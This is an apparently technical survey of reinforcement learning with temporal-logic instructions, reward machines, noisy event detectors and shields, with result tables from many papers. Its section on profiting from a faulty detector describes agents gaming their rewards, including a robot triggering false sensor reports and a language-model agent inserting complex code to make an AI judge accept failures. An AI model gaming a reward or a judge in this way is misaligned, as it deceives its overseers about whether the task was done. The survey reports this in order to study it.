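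In SCALAR, the corrections come from the agent's own experience. The planner finds the first action in the plan that the agent has not learned yet. The agent runs the options that lead up to it and then trains on the new one. After the first successes, the language model compares the planning action with a complete record of those runs and corrects the action's preconditions and effects. It needs the complete record because a run can succeed by luck. Suppose a pickaxe requires three pieces of iron but the plan supplies only two. The agent will sometimes find a third piece nearby and succeed, and the start and end of the run alone would suggest that two were enough.

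For collecting a diamond, the draft called for 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron. The corrected model needed only 9, 5 and 1. The agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of test episodes, compared with 67.3% without the corrections and 46.9% for the best agent trained without a plan. Zabounidis and colleagues then changed the game's recipes, with these success rates:

| Changed recipe | PPO without a plan | Plan from the old model | Plan from the repaired model |
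|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| crafting table needs 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

In the last row, the agent with an outdated model did far worse than the agent with no model. The mistake comes early in the plan, so nearly everything after it fails too.

SCALAR also improves on the 2020 method's options, which learn only to finish as quickly as possible. During training, it passes later rewards back to earlier options, so an option for collecting iron can learn not to leave the agent badly hurt next to an enemy, even though the symbolic model doesn't include health or enemies.

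However, training only what the plan requires can hurt performance. In the full version of the game, SCALAR's main agent entered the dungeon in 58.4% of episodes, compared with up to 96.5% for agents without a plan. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that those agents received rewards for all kinds of achievements and learned to fight along the way. SCALAR did better later in the game, reaching the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of episodes, while the other agents never reached them. SCALAR also runs its subtasks in a fixed order, so it lacks the flexibility of partial-order plans.

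### Inventing the missing propositions

SCALAR can correct the preconditions and effects of an action, but only using propositions the designer supplied. If the household model contains *has-key* but no proposition about the type of key, SCALAR cannot add the requirement that the key fit the door. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limitation by starting with no propositions.

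Their robot tries its skills and looks for pairs of attempts that its current model cannot explain. In one kind of pair, the model predicts that both attempts will succeed, but one fails. In another, a success and a failure appear to change the same facts. The system gives the pair to a pretrained model, which proposes a new proposition and then determines from camera images when it is true. The system keeps the proposition only if it helps explain the recorded attempts. In the household, a success with the red key and a failure with another key could lead to a proposition such as "the key fits the door".

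Yang and colleagues want the planner to find a working plan whenever the robot's skills can achieve the goal. They derive the conditions for this and use them to decide when the system needs a new proposition. The method assumes that skills have deterministic outcomes and that the robot can tell whether each attempt succeeded. It also takes the skills as given, so if an agent is still learning its options, the system could treat a failure caused by lack of practice as a sign that a proposition is missing.

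## One trained agent that follows many formulas

An agent trained with a restraining bolt or a reward machine learns one task. It receives the automaton's state as a number that has meaning only for the automaton used in training. The symbolic plans of Illanes and colleagues reduced the training needed for new tasks, but their robot still had to train on each one. Other methods train a single agent on many different tasks and include an encoding of the formula in its input. After training, the user can write a new formula and the agent attempts it without practising it first, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation.

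### LTL2Action and DeepLTL

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that takes the formula itself as input. A formula has a tree structure. In F(coffee ∧ F office), "eventually" is at the top, "and" is below it, and the propositions are at the ends of the branches. A graph neural network passes information along the branches from the propositions to the top, condensing the formula into a list of numbers for the policy. After every step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula as what remains to be done. Once the robot has reached the coffee machine, F(coffee ∧ F office) becomes F office, and at the office it becomes "true". Vaezipoor and colleagues drew tasks from sets of up to about 10³⁹ formulas, and pretrained the network on LTL alone so that it would learn the operators sooner.

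The network still has to learn from examples what "until" and "eventually" mean. Progression also cannot signal success for G ¬plant, because that formula never becomes "true" however long the robot avoids the plant. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark that retrains six methods under the same conditions, tested LTL2Action on a grid of letters. LTL2Action succeeded in 90% of episodes when it had to visit eight letters in order, but in at most 2% for each of the three formulas with an "always". Its training formulas only specified things to reach and things to avoid until then, so it had probably never seen "always" before.

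DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) relies on an automaton for the meaning of the operators. A program translates the formula into the automaton and searches it for paths to acceptance. Each path becomes a list of steps, and each step specifies which combinations of propositions the agent should make true and which it should avoid. The agent trains on random lists of this kind and never on formulas. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, reads the list from the last step back to the current one.

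DeepLTL learns a separate vector for every combination of propositions. Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a crate, a vase, both or neither, and can be in region A, region B, the door area or elsewhere. That makes 16 combinations, and "carry a crate" corresponds to a set of eight of them. The network has to learn during training what those eight have in common.

### From a formula to a choice of routes

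Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replaced these sets with short Boolean formulas, meaning formulas that use only "and", "or" and "not". They call the method StructLTL. One of their test worlds is a walled plane with coloured zones, where a robot steers by distance sensors. The first time it drives into a purple zone, every green zone vanishes until the episode ends. Suppose the user writes

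¬yellow U ((red ∨ purple) ∧ (¬yellow U green))

This means: go to a red or purple zone, then to a green one, and stay out of yellow until that is done. It is one of the paper's test formulas with a prohibition added. The automaton has four states:

| State | Next subgoal | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| q0: start | red ∨ purple | yellow |
| q1: red or purple visited | green | yellow |
| q2: finished | none | none |
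| q3: entered yellow too early | no way forward | – |

A program searches for all paths from the current state to acceptance. For each transition on a path, it collects the combinations of propositions that cause the transition and uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design, to find the shortest equivalent formula. In the warehouse, this turns the eight combinations above into the single word *crate*. If a subgoal contains an "or", the program makes a separate route for each alternative. The example therefore has two routes, red then green and purple then green, both avoiding yellow.

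The agent's value function, which estimates expected return, now scores each route from the robot's current position. The agent follows the route with the highest score. The purple route should score low because green will be gone. The agent must have learned this in training, since neither the formula nor the automaton contains that fact. When the automaton changes state, the program repeats the search and the agent chooses again.

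Even after the red route is chosen, the policy needs the later subgoals as well as the current one. Purple also moves the automaton from q0 to q1, so it is not among the things to avoid. A robot given only "reach red, avoid yellow" might therefore drive through a purple zone on the way.

Formulas such as F G green require the robot to stay in green forever from some point on. The trace so far cannot show that this point has been reached, so the agent has an extra action that changes only the automaton's state and commits the robot to staying in green from then on.

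### How the network encodes the subgoals

StructLTL learns a vector e of 16 numbers for each proposition, and a linear transformation that turns the vector for *crate* into one for "not crate". To encode a subgoal, it adds up the vectors within each "and" and passes the sum through a small network f∧. It then adds up the results for all the alternatives in an "or" and passes that sum through another network f∨:

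z = f∨( Σ f∧( Σ e ) )

Because the terms are added, their order does not matter, as in logic. Every formula uses the same parts, so what the agent learns about *crate* in one formula carries over to others.

An attention mechanism then takes later steps into account. It scores every step on the route against the current step, turns the scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum to the encoding of the current step. Before computing the weights, it lowers each step's score by m for every step it is ahead of the current one. In the zone world m is 0.5, so if the learned scores are equal, the next step gets 61% of the current step's weight. In the warehouse m is 5 and the next step gets less than 1%, so a later subgoal matters there only if its learned score is much higher.

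Jackermeier and colleagues trained the agent by giving it a random list of subgoals in each episode, with a reward of 1 for completing the list and −1 for doing something it should have avoided. The lists became harder over seven stages but never had more than two subgoals to reach in sequence. The agents trained with PPO for 20 million steps in the zone world and 200 million in the warehouse. After training, preparing a new formula takes less than half a second, nearly all of it for building the automaton.

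### Success rates on new formulas

The researchers tested StructLTL on 18 formulas that a robot can complete in finite time. They trained ten agents with each method and ran each agent for 512 episodes per formula. The baselines were LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, a 2025 method by Guo and colleagues that gives the policy one subgoal at a time. In the zone world, GenZ-LTL also had hand-written preprocessing that merges the sensor readings into what to reach and what to avoid. This preprocessing does not work in the warehouse, where GenZ-LTL used the full observations. Some of the success rates were:

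| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones: green before red, and yellow after green | 18% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Zones: all four colours in any order | 35% | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Warehouse: region A, then hold a crate, then region B | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Warehouse: carry nothing until region A, then door, then region B | 36% | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Warehouse: take a crate to region B without dropping it on the way | 41% | 67% | 6% | 95% |
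| Warehouse: deliver a crate to region A and a vase to the door | 6% | 52% | 74% | 88% |

StructLTL's success rates ranged from 80% to 99%. Its rate was lowest on the formula that forbids carrying anything before region A, where both DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL did better. The task with all four colours is difficult because the robot must visit green before purple. GenZ-LTL, whose policy is conditioned only on the current subgoal, failed this task about half the time. Where its preprocessing applied, though, GenZ-LTL usually finished in fewer steps.

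The researchers also tested whether agents can combine propositions in new ways. They trained agents in the warehouse on subgoals that joined at most two propositions, then gave them subgoals that joined three, such as holding a crate and a vase in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, depending on the formula, compared with 45% to 77% for GenZ-LTL and 4% to 78% for DeepLTL. DeepLTL did worst when the robot also had to put both objects down. StructLTL could also follow sequences of up to 12 subgoals, although its success rate was lower on longer sequences.

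A success rate counts running out of time and breaking a prohibition as the same failure, but the difference matters to a user who cares mostly about the prohibition. Jackermeier and colleagues also measured violations and report that StructLTL generally had fewer than the baselines on the tested formulas. The method gives no upper limit on violations for a new formula.

### An earlier paper with the same title

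Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, described a different system under the same title. Both systems turn an automaton into Boolean subgoals and choose a route by its estimated value, but they differ in most other respects:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finding short formulas | matches ready-made templates | Quine–McCluskey algorithm |
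| Encoding a subgoal | graph neural network | sums of vectors, as above |
| Including later subgoals | recurrent network | attention |
| Test worlds | chessboard | coloured zones, warehouse |
| Baselines | DeepLTL, with and without an added transformer | LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL |

The 2026 paper supports the changes with experiments that replace one component at a time. With a graph network in place of the sums, the agent learned quickly at first but did not remain stable. A recurrent network did worse than attention. The paper does not run the complete 2025 system, so it does not directly compare the two systems.

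The chessboard is useful for seeing which formulas are hard. The agent is a white king among five black pieces, and the proposition *queen* is true on any square that the queen occupies or attacks. Many squares therefore make several propositions true at once. Giuri and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over five training runs:

| Kind of formula | DeepLTL | 2025 system |
|---|---|---|
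| Reach certain squares, with nothing to avoid | 99% | 99% |
| Avoid two pieces on the way | 92% | 95% |
| Avoid three pieces on the way to a square attacked by a given pair | 69% | 83% |
| Avoid four pieces on the way to a square attacked by the fifth | 91% | 93% |
| Avoid all five pieces until reaching a square attacked by a given pair | 67% | 74% |
| Stay forever where a given piece, or either of two, attacks | 40% | 86% |
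| Stay forever where a combined condition holds, such as queen and pawn | 36% | 77% |

More prohibitions generally made a task harder, and in a separate test all methods did worse as the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five. But the number of prohibitions alone doesn't explain the results in the table, where avoiding four pieces was easier than avoiding three. The target also matters, since both of the hardest finite tasks require a square that two particular pieces attack, and such squares are rarer. The paper doesn't report how well a perfect player would do, so some failures may have been unavoidable.

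Results were least reliable on the "stay forever" formulas. For the combined conditions, the 2025 system's success rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the five training runs, so a single run could have produced a very good agent or a nearly useless one.

### When the value estimates mislead

The choice of route depends entirely on the value function. Jackermeier and colleagues describe its estimate as roughly a lower bound on the probability of success. This is reasonable, since discounting and penalties can only make the value lower than that probability. However, the route with the higher lower bound may not be more likely to succeed.

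Suppose the discount factor is 0.998. A long route takes 400 steps and always succeeds, so its value is 0.998⁴⁰⁰ = 0.45. A short route takes 100 steps and ends in success with probability 0.8 or a broken prohibition with probability 0.2, so its value is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.49. The agent takes the short route and breaks the prohibition one time in five, even though its value estimates are exact. A larger penalty for violations would reverse the choice here, but the designer has to set the penalty before training, without knowing which formulas users will write.

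Wrong value estimates cause further errors. The value function trains on lists of at most two subgoals, but a new formula may require it to compare routes with ten. The agent also picks the route with the highest estimate, so it is more likely to choose one that the network overrates. StructLTL keeps to its choice until the automaton changes state. If the robot sets out for a red zone it cannot reach, it may keep trying until the episode ends. GenZ-LTL also chooses again when a subgoal takes too long, which limits the time lost. The published success rates don't distinguish failures caused by choosing a bad route from failures to carry out a good one.

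How the system handles an impossible formula depends on why it is impossible. F red ∧ G ¬red contradicts itself, so the search finds no path to acceptance in its automaton, and the software can report this before the robot moves. But if the robot has already entered a purple zone, F green is impossible only because of how this world works. Its automaton still has a path to acceptance, so the agent follows the highest-scoring route, however low the score is.

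A designer could have the agent refuse any task that scores below a threshold, but this would work only if impossible tasks reliably got low scores. Agents may have little practice at recognising such tasks, because training programs such as those in the Jaxolotl benchmark are designed to draw feasible ones.

### Competing methods in 2026

*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, SemLTL, that does not search for routes. It attaches to each automaton state a list of numbers that summarises what the state means for the task. States with the same meaning get the same numbers, even if they belong to automata for different formulas. The policy receives these numbers and chooses its actions directly, so it makes the choice between red and purple itself, without a separate comparison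 of scores. Abate and colleagues reported that SemLTL matched or exceeded the best earlier results.

Jaxolotl compares it with the other methods. The benchmark also includes GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues that trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time and a separate value function to score whole routes. The average success rates on finite tasks were:

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
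|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| GenZ-LTL, hand-written preprocessing | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |

The zones here lack the purple rule. StructLTL did best in the warehouse, while GenZ-LTL was nearly perfect wherever its preprocessing applied. The benchmark's creators helped develop DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL, so they are not neutral. However, their versions of all six methods came within 1.1 percentage points of the reference results in the zone world.

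On the letter grid, one of the hardest formulas permanently bans four letters and adds a temporary ban after the agent visits a fifth. DeepLTL satisfied it in 53% of episodes and GCRL-LTL in 72%. Both almost always succeeded at visiting eight letters in order, so the difficulty came from the prohibitions, as it did on the chessboard.

Another test shows why choosing a good route may not be enough. The agent steps onto one of two one-way conveyor belts and must then visit several places in order. Both belts pass every place except the last, which is in a room that only one belt reaches. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. GCRL-LTL scores the whole sequence, but its policy receives only the current subgoal, which the agent can reach on either belt. The other methods generally kept high success rates with up to 32 places. In a harder version,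 where the agent first had to find the belts and then search the rooms, their success rates also fell steeply.

A policy that is given the full task does not necessarily use it. With the purple rule in force, SemLTL succeeded in 67.5% of episodes, about as often as GCRL-LTL, while StructLTL succeeded in 92.7%.

### New combinations, but not new propositions

In all these experiments, "zero-shot" refers to new formulas built from propositions that appeared in training. StructLTL has no vector for a proposition absent from training, and its policy has never learned which sensor readings go with it. If the warehouse gets a new loading bay, someone has to define *loading-bay* in the labelling function and train the agent again.

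Training with a larger vocabulary can lower an agent's success rate. Jackermeier and colleagues added more coloured targets to the robot arm's world but kept the same test formulas, which used only the first eight. StructLTL's success rate dropped sharply beyond nine propositions, and GCRL-LTL had lost most of its success by eleven. Only GenZ-LTL with preprocessing was unaffected, because its policy never learns individual colours. The policy receives sensor readings for a target to reach and targets to avoid, and the designer's code assigns the readings to those two roles.

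*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) extends the vocabulary in a more general way by treating propositions as predicates with parameters, such as pos(x, y, z) for "the gripper is at this point". A small network computes the proposition's vector from the parameters, so the user can name positions that did not appear in training. The agent still cannot handle a new predicate, such as "the box is heavy" when it was trained only on positions and colours.

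With so many possible targets, an agent may never complete a subgoal by chance. Cloete and colleagues let the designer supply a rough measure of how close each proposition is to being true, and they turn it into shaping rewards of the kind used with the restraining bolt. But for "hold the cube and be at this point", rewarding progress on whichever condition is further from being met draws the gripper to a spot between the cube and the target. The designer therefore marks holding as a condition that lasts, so that the rewards guide the arm to the cube first. With the shaping rewards, a simulated robot arm succeeded in 76% to 97% of episodes, depending on the formula, compared with almost none without them.

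StructLTL, PlatoLTL and the methods in the Jaxolotl benchmark all rely on an accurate labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the harder case where the agent must follow many formulas without being told how its observations relate to the propositions.

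## When the agent misjudges which events have happened

Formulas and reward machines depend on correct labels, which a simulator supplied in most of the experiments so far. A real robot has to get them from cameras and other sensors, which sometimes miss events or detect ones that did not happen. The robot waiter at the cocktail party could not observe a guest's age, whereas here the robot can observe the event but may misread it.

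Suppose the coffee sensor falsely reports coffee while the office robot is in a corridor. The automaton moves from q0 ("no coffee yet") to q1 ("has coffee"), and no later label can return it to q0. The robot walks to the office empty-handed, the automaton moves to q2, and the robot receives the full reward. A false report of *plant* is worse for the robot, because nothing it does afterwards can earn the reward. If the sensor misses the coffee machine, the automaton stays in q0, and the robot can still try again.

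Small error rates add up over an episode. If the sensor gives a false report on 1% of steps, independently each time, the automaton has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of advancing by mistake within 20 steps. Over 500 steps, the longest episode that Parac and colleagues allow for the coffee task, the chance is above 99%.

Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect event detectors when they described reward machines in 2020. They called this assumption unrealistic for many real problems and wrote that it is unclear what the machine's next state should be if a detector can fail.

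### Keeping a probability for every state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for later work, compares three ways to track the machine's state with an unreliable detector. The simplest treats the detector's best guess as the truth, so a wrong guess carries over to every later state. Another, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for each machine state.

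To do this, the agent first has to turn a sensor reading into a probability. Parac and colleagues use Bayes' rule with three numbers: how often the sensor reports an event that is there, how often it stays silent when the event is absent, and how common the event is. In their example, the first two numbers are 99%, and 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. Imagine 10,800 readings spread evenly over the cells. The robot is at a coffee machine for 200 of them, and the sensor reports 198. It is elsewhere for the other 10,600, and the sensor gives 106 false reports. So 198 of the 304 reports are correct:

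P(coffee | report) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

There is only one office cell, so the same calculation gives a probability of 0.48 that a report of *office* is true. Even with a 99% sensor, the report is more likely to be false.

The agent then updates its belief, which is the list of probabilities for the machine's states. For each state and each possible label, it multiplies the state's current probability by the label's probability and adds the result to the state that the label leads to. The table continues the example to the office, ignoring the tiny probabilities of events that the sensors did not report:

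| After | No coffee yet | Has coffee | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| a report of *coffee* | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| a report of *office* | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The belief gives a completed delivery a probability of 0.31 (0.65 × 0.48), whereas an automaton that treated both reports as correct would record the delivery as completed. The policy receives the whole belief as input, so it can learn to act differently when the situation is uncertain. *RM-VLM* (2026), which uses vision-language models as detectors, also accounts for each detector's error rates when updating such a belief.

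### When the same error repeats

Independent updating treats every reading as evidence about a new event, which is a mistake when the robot stays in one place. In a test world by Li and colleagues, a robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. Digging there again reveals nothing new, yet the update raises the probability of having gold to 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The trained robot repeatedly dug in the same cells. Parac and colleagues describe the same flaw in the office. If the robot pushes against the wall beside the coffee machine and gets the same reading each time, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96.

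The update is also wrong if the sensor's errors are independent from one step to the next. Two reports from the same cell would then both be false only once in 10,000 times, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 99.5%, while the update gives 88%. If silence followed the first report, the probability should fall back to about 2%, but the update leaves it at 65%. The update cannot lower it because no label leads from "has coffee" back to "no coffee yet". Li and colleagues use this kind of one-way transition to prove that, when an agent sees only part of its environment, independent updating cannot always produce the correct belief, however good the detector.

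Their third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the machine's state from the entire history. In the larger test worlds, a neural network with memory learned to do this from 2,000 episodes with correct labels and machine states. The three methods led to different behaviour:

| Test world | Best guess | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
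| Traffic light | reverses through the crossing, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | stays outside | does the chores |

The car at the traffic light has only a forward-facing camera. When it reverses, it can't see the light, and the light is probably not red, so the best guess is always that the car has broken no rule. In the kitchen, each of three chores has a one-third chance of being done already, but the agent can check only by going in. Independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as a new one-third chance that a chore is done, so after ten steps it gives each chore a 98% probability of being done.

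Agents using temporal dependency modelling learned about as quickly as an agent with correct labels and performed about as well in the end. Agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress. In a fourth world, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, all three methods worked. The detector was least certain when the car was near the distance that counts as touching, and the car could learn to move closer.

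The best method needs correct labels during training, and its network predicts the states of only one machine. A new formula would require a new network, so the method is hard to combine with agents that follow formulas they did not see in training.

### Learning the machine from noisy traces

Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, requires neither correct labels nor a hand-written reward machine. It learns the machine from unreliable sensor reports while the agent trains. The method assumes that the sensors' error rates are known and that errors on different propositions are independent. It also assumes that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person supervises it.

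Prob-IRM first turns each recorded episode into ten definite traces by sampling each event according to its probability. If the episode contained *coffee* and then *office*, each with probability 0.9, about eight of the ten traces will contain both events. Prob-IRM labels the traces as successes, failures or unfinished runs according to the episode's known outcome.

ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for a machine that classifies these traces correctly. Each misclassified trace adds a penalty, which is larger for traces that appear more often. ILASP minimises the size of the machine plus the total penalty, so it can ignore a rare trace caused by a sensor error if classifying that trace correctly would take extra rules.

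The agent trains with PPO, using the learned machine. After each episode, Prob-IRM compares the final belief with the known outcome. If the average mismatch grows too large, ILASP searches for a new machine, which replaces the old one only if it scores better. The examples also include traces generated from the current machine, because a trained agent tends to repeat one route and stop producing evidence about the others.

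The reward at each step is also calculated from the belief, as the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. The agent would therefore receive 0.31 after the office report in the table above. Prob-IRM adds shaping rewards for progress, which sped up learning in the coffee task.

The researchers tested three office tasks and three in WaterWorld, where the agent moves among twelve floating balls and must touch certain colours. They compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives: a hand-written machine with the same kind of belief; ISA, an earlier learning method that treats every label as correct; and PPO with a memory network instead of a machine. In these main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except that both the coffee and mail sensors were noisy when those events could come in any order.

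| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | PPO with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | failed |
| Places A, B, C, D in order | solved except at the highest noise | good only without noise | failed |
| Red, green, blue in order | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | much slower |
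| Red before green, blue at any time | solved at all noise levels | worse with noise | slower, but solved |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at all noise levels | failed even without noise | failed |

An agent given the hand-written machine usually reached similar results sooner, since it did not have to learn the machine first. Prob-IRM did worse on the four places mostly because of one difficult set of maps. ISA failed on the four colours because it received so many conflicting traces at once that ILASP ran out of time.

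The two noisy settings had a "sensor confidence" of 90% and 80%. The paper describes the latter as a 20% error rate, but the noise was milder than that suggests, because the sensors were adjusted so that a report of an event is correct 80% of the time. With two coffee machines on 108 cells, this requires a sensor that is right on about 99.5% of readings. The 99% sensor in the worked example has a confidence of only 65%, which is lower than that of any sensor in the main experiments.

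In a further test on the coffee task, all the sensors were noisy, and Prob-IRM did better than the hand-written machine. The program ends an episode once the estimated probability that the task has succeeded or failed reaches 50%, and false reports gradually raised this probability. It happened to rise more slowly with the learned machine. In another test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the artificial sensors. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed and false reports into a number from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Neither method performed well, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the hand-written machine.

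Longer tasks are harder to learn because fewer of their traces are free of errors. At 80% confidence, agents could learn to visit three places in order, began to struggle with four and did far worse with five. Finding the machine can also take a lot of computation. ILASP used less than 1% of the running time on both coffee tasks, but an average of 27% and up to 75% on the four-place task at the highest noise level.

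A learned machine can also leave out a requirement that the training environment always enforces. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the robot can reach only through the coffee area. Every successful trace contains both events, so the smallest machine that fits the traces requires only *office*. That machine does no harm in this building, but in one with a direct door to the office it would reward a robot that arrives without coffee.

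### Machines that read the raw state

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the separate labelling function by writing conditions on the state directly into the machine. In the paper's version of the office, for example, the transition for reaching the left inner office has the condition 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are the robot's coordinates.

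The designer can supply the whole machine or let a program infer it from the rewards the environment gives. The program starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the environment's, the program stores the episode and searches for the smallest machine that reproduces every reward in the stored episodes. The designer gives the program either a list of possible conditions or a template, such as a box whose limits the program must find.

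In the discrete office, the program found machines equivalent to the true ones, and the agents learned optimal policies. In a continuous office and a modified Mountain Car, where a car has to climb one hill, stop in the valley and climb the other, the policies were good but not optimal. The learned box for the left inner office was off by at most about 0.002. Ordinary deep Q-learning did poorly, even with the last 100 states as input.

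The method assumes exact coordinates and exact rewards. If the same sequence of states led to two different rewards, no machine of any size would fit. The template must also be able to express the event, and ranges of pixel values in a camera image can't express "the robot has coffee". Krug and Neider point out that replacing each condition with a label gives the ordinary reward-machine method, and the two methods performed identically in their tests. The machine now in effect contains the labelling function, so the user can read it, but a wrong coordinate can still trigger a wrong transition.

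In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels and the reward machine together from an expert's behavior, without seeing any rewards. Suppose an expert office robot in cell (4, 6) goes left at the start of an episode but down after visiting the coffee machine. The cell is the same, so the different actions must come from different reward machine states, and the two histories must lead to those states. Each such pair of histories rules out some combinations of labels and reward machines, and a solver finds those that remain.

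Histories of |S| × u² steps are provably always enough for a world with |S| states and a machine with at most u states. For a 4 by 4 grid and a four-state machine, that is 256 steps. In practice, nine steps were enough to recover a task of patrolling four areas in order, but histories of that length still produced 414 million pairs. The active version looks for pairs on which about half of the remaining candidates disagree, so one answer from the expert can eliminate many of them. It needed about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time. In 96.6% of 30 trials, it found the correct solution with histories of 13 steps or fewer.

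This method relies on exact knowledge of the expert instead of reliable labels. It needs the expert's action probabilities after every relevant history, a complete model of a small world and an upper limit on the size of the machine. If someone estimated the probabilities from recordings, a chance difference could look like evidence of a separate machine state. Shehab and colleagues leave robustness to limited data as an open question. The recovered labels also have no names, so the user learns that certain cells belong together but has to work out what the labels mean.

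### Profiting from a faulty detector

The errors so far are accidental, but an agent whose reward depends on reported events may also learn to cause false reports. Suppose the office robot's camera mistakes a poster of a coffee cup for the coffee machine. Going past the poster to the office takes four moves, while delivering real coffee takes ten. With γ = 0.9, the false delivery is worth 0.73 and the real one 0.39, so a Q-learning agent will learn to go past the poster.

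Even if the camera misreads the poster on only one step in five, independently each time, the robot can wait there until a false report comes, which still yields 0.52 on average. When an agent is instead penalized for violations, it gains from missed reports. For example, the robot could step on the plant where the camera cannot see it.

No published experiment with reward machines or temporal-logic rules seems to have measured how often trained agents exploit gaps in their detectors. The closest experiments are those of Li and colleagues, but their agents received the true rewards during training, so a false report never earned them extra reward. The car that reversed through red lights did in a sense exploit such a gap, since its tracker recorded no violation, but it still received the penalty when it got home. Li and colleagues attribute its behaviour to the tracker's inability to represent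 uncertainty.

Prob-IRM could reward an agent for events that never happened, because it calculates rewards from the agent's belief about what has happened. A robot that stays at the coffee machine and gets the same reading three times raises its belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96, and its later reward at the office rises by almost half. Parac and colleagues write that such overestimates had minimal practical impact in their experiments. But their learning curves show average returns, not how often an agent earned a reward for an event that never happened.

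Related fields offer more direct evidence. In a 2D navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), reward models trained with the comparison methods wrongly rated movement past the goal as good, which rewards an agent for overshooting. The proposed remedy is to search for imagined behaviour with the highest predicted reward and ask a person to judge it before deployment. This reduced the share of bad or neutral states that the model rated as good, and the agent then did the intended task.

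Language-model agents have exploited faulty judges during training. In *Gaia2* (2026), a language model judged whether an agent had completed its task, and the judgement served as the reward. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept failures. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, concludes that an agent can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the trigger. In one case, the trigger was the word "python", and the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, and the review attributes this to the small advantage that the error offered. A robot in front of a poster may still exploit such an error, because it can keep trying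 within the same episode.

An agent that keeps a belief instead of a single state still has the incentive. The 65% figure for a coffee report holds for a robot that visits all cells equally often. If a robot seeks out the poster, most of its reports will be false, but each one will still enter the update as 65% likely to be true. In the traffic-light and kitchen worlds, Li and colleagues kept retraining their detectors on the agent's own behaviour. This could correct such a figure, but it requires a source of correct labels.

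## Blocking forbidden actions instead of rewarding obedience

A restraining bolt or a penalty changes an agent's rewards, but the agent can still carry out any action. A shield removes or replaces actions that could break a rule before they reach the environment. It needs information about what each action may lead to. The designer can supply a model of the environment or specify directly when each action is allowed, or the shield can use a world model that the agent learns from experience. The strength of the guarantee that the agent will follow the rules depends mostly on which of these sources the shield uses.

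### A game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from two automata. One tracks the rule, as in the earlier methods, and the other is a coarse model of the environment that lists what may happen after each action but not how likely it is. Together they define a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks what happens next. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent, though it is not really hostile, forces the shield to prepare for every outcome in the model.

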